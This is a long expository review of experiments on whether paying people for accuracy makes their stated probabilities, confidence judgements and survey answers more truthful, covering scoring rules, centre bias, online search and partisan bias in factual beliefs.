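Payment doesn't always eliminate answers of 50%. Under the quadratic rule, 50% is the safe report, which may be why Offerman and colleagues' paid participants chose it so often. Offerman and Asa Palley later showed that loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, could explain the pattern. When they changed the rule to give less weight to payments that felt like losses, participants reported the known probabilities correctly.

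### Confidence in one's own answers

Psychologists often ask people how likely it is that an answer they have just given is right, or that they will remember something later. They assess these ratings for calibration and resolution. Calibration is the match between average confidence and actual success, so someone who is 70% confident on average should be right 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to tell successes from failures. A student who says 60% for every question and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, because her ratings don't distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones.

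The evidence is mixed on whether payment makes confidence judgements more accurate. It could help because people may want to seem more confident than they are. Healy counts Massoni and colleagues' comparison of the matching-probability method with unpaid answers as a tie. Hollard, Massoni and Vergnaud (2016) found that the matching-probability method gave more accurate confidence reports than an unpaid question. In the working-paper version, according to Schlag and colleagues, unpaid answers did better than the quadratic rule. If so, the choice of payment rule mattered at least as much as the decision to pay.

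Payment has often made people more confident without making them more accurate. Lebreton and colleagues found this in perceptual and learning tasks, and overconfidence grew with the size of the reward. When they threatened people with losses for inaccuracy, overconfidence fell somewhat. Other researchers have asked people for ranges that should contain the true answer 90% of the time. People usually make these ranges too narrow. Meloy and colleagues found that payment made them narrower still, whereas Michał Krawczyk, who used a scoring rule designed for ranges, found that payment improved calibration.

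Bröder and colleagues studied how people predict their own memory. Participants saw 60 German nouns for three seconds each and typed after each one the chance that they would recall it. After a short distraction, they had five minutes to write down as many words as they could. Everyone earned money for the words they recalled. Half the participants could also gain or lose up to 5 cents on each prediction. In the table, resolution is 1 if every remembered word received a higher prediction than every forgotten one, and 0 if predictions and memory were unrelated.

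| Experiment | Predictions | Average prediction | Average overestimate | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (128 people) | Unpaid | 38% | 0.5 points | 0.35 |
| 1 (128 people) | Paid | 50% | 14 points | 0.46 |
| 2 (129 people) | Unpaid | 44% | 1 point | 0.34 |
| 2 (129 people) | Paid | 53% | 9 points | 0.38 |

The unpaid predictions were almost perfectly calibrated, and payment made them too high in both experiments. Resolution improved moderately in the first experiment, but the small difference in the second could easily be chance. The second experiment also varied letter size. People expect to remember words in large type better, although letter size had no detectable effect on recall. Payment did not significantly reduce this illusion.

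However, Bröder and colleagues did not use a proper scoring rule. For a prediction *q*, their scheme paid 5 × (2*q* − 1) cents if the word was remembered and deducted the same amount if it was forgotten. Like other linear formulas, this rewards exaggeration, so the poor calibration is weak evidence about how a proper rule would have performed.

Exaggeration does not fully explain the result. The same formula rewards a prediction of zero for any word with less than an even chance of recall. Participants remembered fewer than half the words, so exaggeration should have pushed many predictions down, yet the average rose by 9 to 12 points. Bröder and colleagues suggest that the prospect of winning money put people in a good mood and made them optimistic. This fits Lebreton and colleagues' finding that possible gains raise confidence and possible losses lower it. People may also enjoy betting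 on themselves. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that this preference leads people to overstate beliefs about their own performance by 18% under the matching-probability method.

People can also change the performance they are predicting, like the student who chooses a wrong answer on purpose. Bröder and colleagues imagine a participant who memorises the first six words, gives each a 100% chance and every other word zero, and then recalls exactly six. Their experiment therefore always paid more for recalling another word than anyone could gain by not recalling it to match a prediction. Other studies lacked this protection. In two experiments with real exams, students who could earn money for accurate estimates of their results became less overconfident only because they did better in the exams, not because their confidence fell.

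### Does task difficulty explain the mixed results?

If Camerer and Hogarth are right, payment should help most with problems that are hard enough for effort to matter but within the person's skill. Burfurd and Wilkening's experiment comes close to testing this directly. They sorted participants by whether they had a basic grasp of Bayes' rule, and payment reduced errors among those who did. For the rest, payment made no difference when the evidence called for a revised probability, and it made answers worse when the evidence was uninformative and the probability should have stayed the same. Like the people who abandoned the formula for predicting honours, these participants may have felt that they had to do something because they were being paid.

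Difficulty would also explain why a month's income improved answers only on the easy version of the prior-probability problem in Enke and colleagues' study. The same account fits Sonnemans and Offerman's null result, since the flat-fee group worked just as hard as the paid group. But it is so flexible that whenever payment has no effect, one can say afterwards that the task was too easy, that it was too hard, or that people were already motivated. Researchers only really test the account when they measure effort and skill separately, as Burfurd and Wilkening did with skill.

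Burdea and Woon found that less-educated participants were more accurate under the complex payment rules than under a flat fee. This is surprising if education is a fair measure of skill, because payment should then have helped these participants least. Their explanation is that the quality of answers depends more on how well people understand the task and how much thought the incentives prompt than on whether the rule makes honesty optimal in theory. If so, a complicated rule might help some people by making them slow down.

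Difficulty also doesn't explain the dice experiment, where payment pulled answers towards 50%, or the memory experiments, where it pushed confidence up. In both cases, payment gave people new reasons to change their reports, apart from any effect on their effort. Comparisons between studies are also unreliable because "payment" can mean a logarithmic rule, a quadratic rule or a linear bet, which reward different answers.

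Most of these experiments also asked people for little except their beliefs. Schlag and colleagues point out that such participants give the questions their full attention, so the results may understate how much payment improves accuracy in a longer, more complicated experiment. After an hour of bargaining games, for example, unpaid participants may answer 50% without much thought.

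## Can payment rules make reports less truthful?

Unpaid participants may answer 50% to avoid thinking, but some payment rules also seem to push people towards 50%, even when they have nothing to work out. Danz and colleagues found this with the binarized scoring rule, which pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. They asked people to report a probability shown on the screen, and many reported a different number. In theory the rule makes risk aversion irrelevant, and it had outperformed the quadratic rule in early experiments.

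Economists call a rule incentive compatible if, in theory, telling the truth is the respondent's best choice. Danz and colleagues argue that a rule should also be behaviourally incentive compatible, meaning that its incentives lead real people to tell the truth. They propose two minimum conditions. First, giving people more information about the incentives should make them more truthful. Second, if people choose directly among the possible payments, with no mention of beliefs, most should pick the one that is best in theory. The binarized rule failed both conditions.

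### Repeating a known probability

The participants were students in Pittsburgh, and each played ten rounds. In every round, the experimenters randomly picked a red urn or a blue urn, with a 20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80% chance of red. The screen showed this chance as a number out of ten. Participants first reported the chance that the urn was red, which required no calculation. They then saw two balls from the chosen urn, one at a time, and gave a new report after each. The prize was $8, and one report from each of two rounds counted for payment.

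The experimenters told everyone that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Five groups of about 60 people differed in what else they knew. The first group answered with a slider, and the screen showed the chance of winning at each position. Someone who reported a 30% chance that the urn was red, for example, would have a 51% chance of winning the $8 prize if it was red and a 91% chance if it was blue. The second group also had a calculator that combined the two figures into a single chance of winning. The third group saw no figures. They could ask for the details at the end, but only one person did.

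The fourth group also started without figures, but after each round they saw the chance of winning that their reports had earned. The fifth read a short verbal description of how the experimenters would decide who won.

Danz and colleagues counted a first report as false if it differed at all from the stated chance. The last two columns of the table show the direction of the false reports when the stated chance was not 50%. The false reports in neither column were on the wrong side of 50%.

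| What participants saw | False reports, chance of 50% | False reports, other chances | Towards 50% | Towards the nearer extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures for every report | 24.6% | 52.8% | 28.3% | 17.2% |
| Figures and a calculator | 21.6% | 39.8% | 16.9% | 16.4% |
| No figures | 23.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Feedback, first two rounds | 23.6% | 20.0% | 3.1% | 15.4% |
| Feedback, last two rounds | 25.5% | 40.6% | 8.7% | 27.5% |
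| Verbal description | 19.6% | 27.8% | 10.8% | 13.1% |

People who could see the figures misreported more than half of the chances that were not 50%, while those who could not see them misreported a fifth. Half of the group without figures gave the correct number in all ten rounds, compared with 15% of those who saw figures. Few of the errors were slips of the slider, since the average false report among those who saw figures was about 17 points off. In the *Online Appendices*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) repeat the comparison, ignoring errors of five points or less. For chances other than 50%, the rate of false reports is then 41% with figures and 15% without.

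Centre bias is the tendency to report too close to the middle. In the appendices, Danz and colleagues estimate that reports in the first group were on average 22% of the way from the stated chance to 50%. The figure was 29% for chances of 20% and 80%, so people reported an 80% chance as about 71% on average. Without the payment figures, the estimated bias was 3%, too small to distinguish from zero.

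The evidence from the group that learned about the incentives through feedback is more mixed. False reports in this group became more common over the ten rounds, which supports the claim that seeing the incentives makes people less truthful. But most of the increase came from reports that were too close to 0% or 100%. These figures come from only a few rounds and 60 people, so the direction is uncertain.

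Some participants may have suspected a trick, because repeating a number is an odd task. People's reports after seeing the balls are a useful check because they required some thought. When the correct answer was moderately high or low, 11.6% of the first group's answers were exactly 50%, compared with 2.9% in the group without figures.

The bias also appears under the quadratic rule. Danz and colleagues ran the same comparison online with that rule, using 60 people in each group. For chances other than 50%, participants misreported 39.2% of the time when given figures and 25.6% of the time when not.

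Other researchers have begun to check these results. Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data in a *Replication Report* for the Institute for Replication and confirmed the centre bias. This makes a mistake in the analysis less likely, but it does not test whether new participants would behave the same way. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, registered a new test that asked people to predict outcomes of the UK National Lottery, which has known odds. He hoped to recruit 140 people at a conference, but only eight took part, and the registry lists no results.

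### Why would anyone move towards 50%?

The payment figures can make a report closer to 50% look better than a truthful one. Suppose the chance of red is 80%. If a participant truthfully reports 80%, she has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and a 36% chance if it is blue. If she reports 70%, those chances become 91% and 51%, so she loses five percentage points in one case and gains fifteen in the other. But because red is four times as likely as blue, her overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%.

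One participant chose to report close to 50% because this gave a 75% chance of the $8 whichever urn the experimenters had picked, and described the choice as risk averse. When the chance of red was 80%, reporting this way lowered the chance of winning by nine percentage points without reducing the risk, since the result would still be $8 or nothing. People who were more risk averse in a separate set of choices did not misreport more often.

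Danz and colleagues used the calculator to separate confusion about the sums from other causes. Of the first group's false reports of chances other than 50%, they attribute 38% to the task itself, because people made that many errors without any figures. They attribute the roughly 25% that the calculator removed to trouble combining the two chances. The remaining 37% would then come from something else about the incentives, such as a wish to even out the chances of winning.

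This breakdown is rough because it assumes that everyone with the calculator understood it. In that group, people who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, misreported less. Some lower scorers may have stayed confused, in which case confusion explains more than a quarter of the false reports.

To test the incentives on their own, Danz and colleagues asked 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lottery tickets, without asking them to report a belief. Each pair had a red and a blue ticket, whose chances of winning matched those for one of the reports under the binarized rule. Participants knew the red ticket would count with a 20% chance in one decision and a 30% chance in another. At 20%, the best pair had a 36% chance of winning on the red ticket and a 96% chance on the blue one, or 84% overall.

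Most people chose a pair other than the best one. At 20%, about 51% chose a pair with more equal chances and 20% chose one with less equal chances, so at most 30% can have chosen the best pair. At 30%, the same calculation gives at most 43%. In a later review, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (2024), Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson call this a direct test, and call observing how people behave under the full rule an indirect test. They conclude that the most popular ways of paying for beliefs discourage truthful reports.

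The direct test is demanding because participants were not told which choice was best and had to calculate eleven weighted averages to find it. Their choices were more scattered than reports under the rule itself. A respondent who is told that honest reporting is in her interest does not need to make these calculations if she believes it. Still, the result shows that the incentives are not attractive enough to produce honest reports without that assurance.

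### How centre bias can change a finding

A small bias in every report can matter if it affects one group more than another. In 2007, Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found that men were more likely than women with similar scores to enter a competition, partly because the men were more confident. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 147 students in California and analysed the results for the 142 who identified as male or female. The students added two-digit numbers for two minutes, first for 50 cents per correct answer and then in a four-person tournament that paid the winner $2 per correct answer. They chose one of these schemes for a third round, then reported their chances of having finished in each place in the tournament.

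Half the students saw the payment figures for their reports. In the other half, men gave themselves a 15-point higher chance of finishing first than women with similar scores. Among students who saw the figures, the gap was only 4 points and could easily have been chance. Men had more extreme beliefs, so their reports had further to move towards the middle.

The smaller confidence gap changed how much confidence appeared to explain the choice of scheme. Without the figures, women were 26 percentage points less likely than men to enter the tournament, and adjusting for confidence reduced the difference to 15 points. With the figures, the difference was 36 points before the adjustment and 38 after it. A researcher who had only the results with the figures would conclude that confidence did not explain the difference.

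The 11-point difference between the two estimates of the confidence gap is in the direction that centre bias predicts, but it could have arisen by chance. Each estimate comes from about 70 people, and their standard errors together imply a margin of roughly 8 points on the difference.

Stated confidence still predicted individual choices. Without the figures, a student who gave herself a 10-point higher chance of finishing first was about 13 points more likely to enter the tournament, compared with about 10 points with the figures. Centre bias can therefore hide a difference between groups while preserving much of the link between belief and behaviour.

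### Complex rules and plain questions

The Pittsburgh urn experiment compared ways of presenting a payment rule. All the participants, including those who saw no figures, could win money for accurate reports, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have answered an unpaid question more truthfully. Three other studies come closer to testing this.

In 2022, Ingrid Burfurd and Tom Wilkening compared the matching-probability method with an unpaid question. Besides the differences by skill described earlier, they found that errors varied less between easy and hard problems with the payment rule than with the unpaid question, probably because payment made people think harder about the hard problems.

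In a follow-up, participants also took a test of general reasoning and completed a measure of willingness to think carefully. High scorers made fewer errors under both methods, but there was no clear sign that they gained more from the payment rule. Using the rule well may require a skill quite specific to probability, so a clever participant could still struggle with the rule.

Burdea and Woon (2021), in *Online Belief Elicitation Methods*, compared the binarized rule and the matching-probability method with a flat fee. They asked about stated probabilities, factual knowledge and what other people knew. The flat fee took the least time, and the matching-probability method was the hardest to understand. As mentioned earlier, people gave more answers of exactly 50% under the flat fee. This is the reverse of the Pittsburgh pattern, where people gave more such answers when they saw the payment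 figures. An answer of 50% can come from someone skipping the question or from someone responding strategically to the payment rule.

*A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, a later study by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, again compared the two rules with an unpaid question. Participants took longer under both rules and found them harder. According to a research centre's summary, *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, neither rule improved average accuracy. Errors were larger under both rules than under the unpaid question. They tended to go in a consistent direction under the binarized rule and were less systematic under the matching-probability method.

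Numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, reduced errors under the matching-probability method but not under the binarized rule, which performed poorly at all skill levels. Participants who found the matching-probability method difficult often tried harder and became more accurate as a result, but this did not happen with the binarized rule. Perhaps effort helps with the matching-probability method because comparing the bet with the lottery means thinking about how likely the event is, while under the binarized rule a person may spend the same effort comparing payments.

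These results make it hard to defend a complicated payment rule for a short online questionnaire about known probabilities. Someone who is told that a probability is 30% and asked to report it has no reason to lie, so payment can do little to make her answer more honest, but the rule can still confuse her. The results are less informative about beliefs that take time to form or that people want to hide.

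### Income from the event, and bets on oneself

Payment can also distort reports when people fully understand how they are paid. In many experiments, participants already earn money from the event they are predicting. In the same 2013 work that compared small and large rewards, Olivier Armantier and Nicolas Treich showed that when risk-averse people have a stake in an event or can bet on it, proper scoring rules distort their reports in complicated ways.

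The respondent from earlier, who values money at its square root and thinks rain is 70% likely, does best under the $10 quadratic rule by reporting about 65%. If she will also receive $10 if it rains, her best report falls to about 58%, because a lower report pays more on a dry day, when she misses the other $10. If the extra $10 comes on a dry day instead, her best report rises to about 74%. A researcher who compared two such people could mistake this 16-point gap for a difference in optimism. An unpaid question would avoid this because she could not use her report to hedge.

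In 2010, Mariana Blanco and colleagues tested how often participants hedge, using the remedy described earlier of paying for either the decision or the report. They found no major problem in ordinary circumstances, but many participants hedged when the opportunity was easy to see and the incentive was strong. Some also expected other people to hedge and chose their own actions accordingly, so paying for beliefs can change the behaviour that those beliefs are supposed to explain.

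A different problem arises when people predict their own success. Jean-Pierre Benoît, Juan Dubra and Giorgia Romagnoli studied people's preference for betting on themselves. The matching-probability method asks a person to choose between a bet on her own performance and a lottery. Someone who believes she has a 60% chance of passing a test may turn down a lottery with a 65% chance of winning because she would rather win by her own skill. Her reported belief will then be higher than her actual belief, even though she understood the method and chose the option she preferred.

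To measure this, they designed an alternative that reduces the effect of the preference. The 18% overstatement would turn a belief of 60% into a report of about 71%. Motives other than money accounted for at least 27% of what would normally count as overconfidence. An unpaid question doesn't involve this bet, although people may still exaggerate to impress the researcher or themselves.

### Is the payment at fault, or the way researchers present it?

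The strong effect of a few figures on a screen suggests that presentation matters at least as much as the payment formula. The question's format can matter too. A common format gives people several ranges, such as inflation of 0% to 2% or 2% to 4%, and asks for the probability of each. Eyting and Schmidt (2021) found that the choice of ranges influenced the answers. People found it quicker and easier to give several single-number predictions instead, and these reports agreed better with a decision they made afterwards. An unpaid survey that uses preset ranges may have the same problem, so removing the payment would not solve it.

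*Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, by Healy and Kagel, is the most direct reply to the Pittsburgh results. It compares the binarized rule, the matching-probability method presented as a list of choices, and a version with no payment details. Participants answered some questions alone and others in pairs. Each pair had to agree on a number in a chat window, so the researchers could read what people believed and whether they planned to report something else.

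Misreporting on easy questions was rare. One question showed a jar with 12 red balls out of 20. Among people answering alone, 97% correctly reported 60% under the binarized rule, as did 92% with the list and 92% with no payment details. For a coin flip, the figures were 85%, 92% and 94%. The pairs did at least as well as individuals on both questions under every method.

The chats contained few attempts to manipulate the payment. Two people independently read them and looked for pairs who tried out different reports to see what they would earn, or who agreed on a belief and then reported another number. Under the binarized rule, 18 of 61 pairs did at least one of these, but only 8 reported a number that differed from their belief. With the list, 3 of 61 did so, and without payment details none of the 31 pairs did.

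Participants experimented with the payments mostly on harder questions. One pair discussing the capital of Australia raised their report from 90% to 100% after noticing that the higher report seemed to give a better chance of winning. Healy and Kagel conclude that people tend to consult the payment figures when they don't know the answer. This is a problem for researchers who want to measure uncertainty, because it happens when people are most uncertain.

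The easy questions are only a partial test of centre bias, because someone who starts from 60% can move only ten points before reaching the middle, and someone who starts from 50% is already there. Danz and colleagues found the strongest bias at 20% and 80%. But their participants also misreported a 50% chance about a quarter of the time, well above the error rate for the coin flip, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

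Healy and Kagel think the screen design is a likely reason the results differed. The Pittsburgh participants used a slider, which made it harder to enter an exact number, and the payment figures changed whenever they moved it. The stated probability was displayed in small type and was easy to overlook. Healy and Kagel had people type their answers. They also ran their own version of the Pittsburgh experiment online, with about 100 people in each group, and concluded that the result was sensitive to the interface. They changed several things at once, including the population, the wording and the size of the payments, and they caution against calling this a failed replication. A poor slider can't fully explain the original result, because the group that wasn't shown payment figures also used a slider and was far more truthful.

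Healy shows in his lecture slides that every smooth proper scoring rule contains this tempting trade-off. If a person believes an event has an 80% chance of happening, lowering her report slightly must raise her payment if the event doesn't happen by four times as much as it lowers her payment if it does. Otherwise she could raise her average payment by reporting a different number. The matching-probability method has the same four-to-one ratio, but people don't see it when they compare a bet with a series of lotteries, one row at a time.

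Healy and Kagel recommend this list of choices. They suggest explaining it in the opening instructions, leaving it off the answer screen, and telling participants that the truth maximises their expected earnings. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* gives similar advice and suggests putting the details in an optional pop-up window. In the 2026 survey *Belief elicitation and learning*, Holt also argues for replacing the quadratic rule with a menu of choices instead of repairing it with binarized payments. The explanation still needs care. When experimenters dropped the comprehension quiz before one version of the matching-probability method, reports became less accurate and answers of 0% and 100% rose sharply.

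Hiding the incentives gave Danz and colleagues the most accurate reports, but they are uneasy about doing so because people are paid so that they will respond to the payment. Their short verbal description was a compromise, and it produced about as many truthful reports as giving no details. They also suggest asking for less precision. If a theory predicts that someone will act whenever she thinks the chance is above 30%, the researcher can ask only whether her belief is above or below that. Or the researcher can ask which outcome is most likely and pay a prize if it happens. These questions provide less detail, but the respondent loses more by answering wrongly and cannot give a middling report.

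None of these proposals requires researchers to stop paying. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones. But the most truthful group in their own experiment knew only that a prize was available and that accuracy gave them the best chance of winning it. The prize may have made them careful, or the advice to be accurate might have worked as well with a flat fee. The experiment had no flat-fee group to test this.

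Healy and Kagel's data suggest that the payment formula may have had little effect on what participants reported. They also tested a linear rule that rewards exaggeration. For the jar with 60% red balls, a truthful report gave a 52% chance of winning and a report of 100% gave a 60% chance. Participants could see the payment figures, but nobody told them which report was best. About 90% of those answering alone still reported 60%, and only two people reported 100%.

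## Does payment change survey answers about public facts, politics and other people?

Survey respondents can often look up the answer online, and they may want a particular answer to be true. Neither applies to someone looking at a jar in which 12 of the 20 balls are red. Paying respondents may lead them to think harder about what they already know, look up the answer, or give up an answer that makes them or their political party look good. If they look it up, a researcher who asked for a prior belief gets a posterior. Any of these can make answers more accurate, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show which one happened.

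### Thinking harder and looking things up

In *Incentives, Search Engines, and the Elicitation of Subjective Beliefs* (2019), Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues tested payment for accuracy in an annual survey of German adults about education. In 2017, 3,696 people answered online, on their own devices, for tokens worth about €0.70. For each of two questions, a random half could earn about €0.33 more if their answer fell within a band around the true value. The band was wide enough that half of the previous year's answers would have fallen within it.

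In one question, respondents read that workers who had completed an apprenticeship took home €1,850 a month on average. They then estimated the averages for workers with no professional qualification and for university graduates. The correct answers were €1,400 and €2,750. Paid respondents spent about 20 seconds longer on this question but were no more accurate. Among unpaid respondents, 55% gave a figure for unqualified workers that was inside the band. Payment raised this share by only 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.

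The other question asked how much Germany spends each year on a child in a public school. The correct answer was €7,400, but most people guessed too low, and 16% of unpaid respondents gave a figure below €100. Payment did improve accuracy on this question, raising the share of answers inside the band (€1,332 to €13,468) from 37% to 50%.

Many paid answers were exactly €6,000, €6,300, €6,500 or €6,700, all of which appeared among the top Google results for the question. Only 50 unpaid respondents gave a figure from those results, compared with 277 paid respondents. The German statistical office publishes figures on school spending, so people could find them easily. Grewenig and colleagues had to calculate the earnings figures from survey data, so searching for those would have helped much less.

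They tested this explanation in 2018 on a new sample of 4,046 people. Nobody was paid for accuracy, but a randomly chosen group read that they could use a search engine for the school spending question. This message raised the share who said they had searched by 14 percentage points, from 1% among the others. It had much the same effect on answers as payment did.

| Answers about school spending | Effect of payment (2017) | Effect of encouraging search (2018) |
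|---|---|---|
| Inside the band | +13 points | +9 points |
| Within 10% of the truth | +4 points | +5 points |
| Matching a top search result | +12 points | +9 points |
| Below €100 | −6 points | No clear change |
| Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

Search probably explains most of the 13-point gain from payment. The share of answers that matched a search result rose by 12 points, but more than a third of the people who gave them would presumably have answered within the band anyway, so by this estimate search explains about 7 points. That leaves out people who searched but didn't give one of the top figures. About a third of the extra searchers in 2018 were in this group, and allowing for similar people in 2017 raises the estimate to about 11 points. The rest of the gain may come from people taking more care. Payment reduced absurdly low answers while encouragement to search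 did not, although such answers were already rarer in 2018.

When Grewenig and colleagues asked the question again about two weeks later, without paying anyone for accuracy, the people they had paid the first time were still 11 points more likely to answer inside the band. So payment had changed what these people believed, which is a problem for a researcher who plans to interview them again.

To keep respondents from looking up answers, researchers can ask about facts that are hard to find online or set a time limit, though a limit short enough to prevent searching may also prevent careful thought.

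In the 2019 version of their paper, Grewenig and colleagues concluded from the earnings question that unpaid answers don't suffer from careless or self-serving reporting. That conclusion is too broad, because few people have a reason to flatter themselves when guessing average pay, and they can't recall a figure they never knew by thinking for another 20 seconds. In the version published in 2022, Grewenig and colleagues more cautiously describe a trade-off between getting people to try harder and prompting them to look up the answer.

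### Forecasts

Two experiments on economic expectations found no effect of payment. Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart (2020) asked about the chance of a recession, and Peter Andre and colleagues (2022) asked about unemployment. People can look up forecasts of next year's unemployment rate, but not the rate itself. The lack of an effect fits the result for earnings, since most households learn little more about the economy by thinking about it for longer.

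Managers forecasting their own firm's sales have more information to draw on. Nicholas Bloom, Mihai Codreanu and Robert Fletcher (2025) asked firms to predict their future revenue and paid them if the prediction came within 10% of the actual figure. According to Healy, higher payments reduced overconfidence. Looking up information is less of a concern here, because managers normally check the order book before making a decision that depends on sales.

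Under this payment rule, which Healy examines, the guess most likely to win a manager the prize is close to the revenue she thinks most likely, as with other prizes for landing within a band. It is slightly higher than that revenue because a 10% band is wider around a larger figure.

### Beliefs that excuse the believer

On other questions, people have a reason to prefer one answer. Someone who has just decided not to give money away may like to think that few others give. In *Belief elicitation under competing motivations*, Gangadharan, Grossman and Xue (2024) ran a giving experiment and asked participants what others had done. When participants were not paid for accuracy, those who had not given reported that giving was rare, much like the selfish trust-game players who misstated their beliefs about their opponents.

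A simple payment for accuracy did not reduce this bias, but Gangadharan and colleagues found no such bias with a method that made the money at stake more prominent. Perhaps people hold on to a comforting excuse when they hardly notice the reward.

This seems to conflict with the Pittsburgh urn experiment, where participants who saw the payment figures became less truthful. The people who had not given already had a motive to misreport, so payment could correct their self-serving answers. The urn participants had no obvious reason to misreport a known probability until they saw the figures, so the same payment could distort answers that would otherwise have been neutral.

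The difference between givers' and non-givers' reports could also narrow because the method pulls everyone's report towards the middle, without making anyone more honest, just as showing the payment figures narrowed the confidence gap between men and women. Researchers can check for this by comparing each group's reports with how many people actually gave.

### Paying Democrats and Republicans for correct answers

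American survey respondents often give answers that favour their party, even about public facts. Unemployment fell from 7.1% in 1980 to 5.5% in 1988, under the Republican president Ronald Reagan. When a national survey asked about this in 1988, over 80% of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30% of strong Democrats did. Many political scientists took such gaps as evidence that the two parties' supporters believe different things.

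In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015) tested whether payment changes survey answers about facts such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They surveyed 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008, and paid some of them for each correct answer, $1 in 2004 and $2 in 2008. Time limits, which were 60 seconds a question in 2004, made it harder to look up the answers.

*Partisan Bias in Surveys* (Bullock and Lenz, 2019) reports a measure of bias that compares errors favourable to a respondent's party with unfavourable ones. In 2004, when George W. Bush was president, a Republican who underestimated unemployment made a favourable error, and one who overestimated it made an unfavourable error. Without payment, favourable errors were 12 percentage points more common than unfavourable ones. Payment reduced the difference to 6 points.

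Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, found similar effects in two experiments. They measured the gap between the parties' average answers on a 100-point scale. In one experiment, each correct answer earned a lottery entry worth about 17 cents on average, and the gap fell from 12 points to 5. In the other, each correct answer earned between 10 cents and $1, and the gap fell from 15 points to 6. Larger payments reduced the gap more, and $1 removed about 80% of it. So a gap that remains after a small payment does not necessarily reflect a sincere difference in belief.

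People might have given answers they did not believe because they thought a university researcher wanted liberal ones. If so, payment should have had its largest effect on questions where the facts favoured Democrats. It reduced the gap by 7 points on those questions and by 12 points on questions where the facts favoured Republicans. Payment may also have made some answers less honest than unpaid ones, because the experimenters paid for the official figure. A respondent who distrusts government statistics may report the published unemployment rate for the money while believing that the real rate is much higher.

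Asking for accurate answers sometimes works as well as paying for them. In the 2008 survey, Prior and colleagues told some unpaid respondents that the government collects economic statistics and that accurate answers were really important to the research. This worked as well as paying $2 per answer. In 2016, Grewenig and colleagues put a very similar message before their question about school spending, but answers did not become more accurate. The German respondents mostly lacked the knowledge and had no obvious party to defend, so an appeal to honesty could do little. Appeals are unreliable even for partisan questions, since neither Bullock and colleagues nor Adam Berinsky found a clear effect from brief ones.

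Prior and colleagues called their findings "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy", because partisans seemed to know more than they admitted. A 2013 post on the economics website Econlib objected that real elections resemble the unpaid survey. One vote almost never decides an election, so a voter loses almost nothing by acting on a partisan error. Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews later tested something close to this by having groups vote on the answers to factual questions and earn money if they were right. The partisan gap was about 60% smaller when a person's own answer decided the outcome. Unpaid answers may therefore be more useful for predicting votes, even if respondents know the correct answer.

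Payment sometimes removes less of the gap. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar asked about more heated subjects, including voter fraud, climate change and crime by immigrants, and found that payment reduced the partisan divide by a third. Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reported the study as evidence that the parties' supporters really hold different beliefs. Others cite the same result as evidence of insincerity. The result supports both readings, since payment removed some of the divide but left most of it.

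### Inflation forecasts around the 2024 election

Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year, once in September 2024, under a Democratic president, and again in March 2025, under a Republican one. About 1,000 people took part each time, and roughly half of the first group returned for the second survey. Building on an earlier experiment by Drobot and colleagues, they offered some randomly chosen respondents up to $10, paid a year later, depending on how close their forecast came to actual inflation. The table gives the average and median forecasts.

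| Forecast of inflation | Democrats, unpaid | Democrats, paid | Republicans, unpaid | Republicans, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024, average | 2.1% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| September 2024, median | 2.0% | 1.9% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| March 2025, average | 14.9% | 6.3% | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| March 2025, median | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

Both parties' supporters expected more inflation when the other party held the presidency. Rholes and Wabitsch used the Wasserstein distance to compare all the answers and not just the averages. This is the average number of percentage points by which the Democrats' answers would have to move to match the distribution of the Republicans' answers. Payment reduced the distance by 75% in September and 66% in March. Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that most of the disagreement is cheap talk.

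Payment narrowed the gap between the medians less. In March, the median Democrat's forecast was 3.2 points above the median Republican's without payment and 2 points above with it. The Wasserstein distance gives a lot of weight to extreme answers. If one Democrat in ten says 50% when she would otherwise have said 5%, the distance can grow by 4.5 points while the median stays the same. Payment removed many such answers. The middle half of Democrats' forecasts in March covered a range of 12 points without payment and 3 points with it.

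An extreme forecast could be a protest against the president or just careless. Payment had its clearest effect on Republicans in September and on Democrats in March, although the task and the payments were the same. If payment had only reduced carelessness, it should have had about the same effect on both parties in both months. So political feeling affected the unpaid answers, but they could still have been sincere. People whose party is out of power may feel gloomy about the economy and give an alarming number without much thought, then reconsider when they are paid for accuracy. Paid respondents may also have looked up a professional forecast, which would bring the two parties' answers closer together. In March, Rholes and Wabitsch recorded whether people left the page and for how long, which is a useful check for this.

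### Insincere, careless or sincerely held?

Suppose a pollster asks a Republican whether unemployment fell under President Obama, which it did. He may know that it fell and deny it to support his party, which Bullock and Lenz call cheerleading. If he is unsure, he may search his memory for bad economic news from those years and stop once he finds some. If he has no idea, he may guess in good faith that a Democratic president was bad for jobs. Or he may have long believed that unemployment rose. Payment rewards both honesty and harder thinking, so it could change his answer in any of these cases except perhaps the last. So if payment narrows the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' answers, that doesn't show that people were lying.

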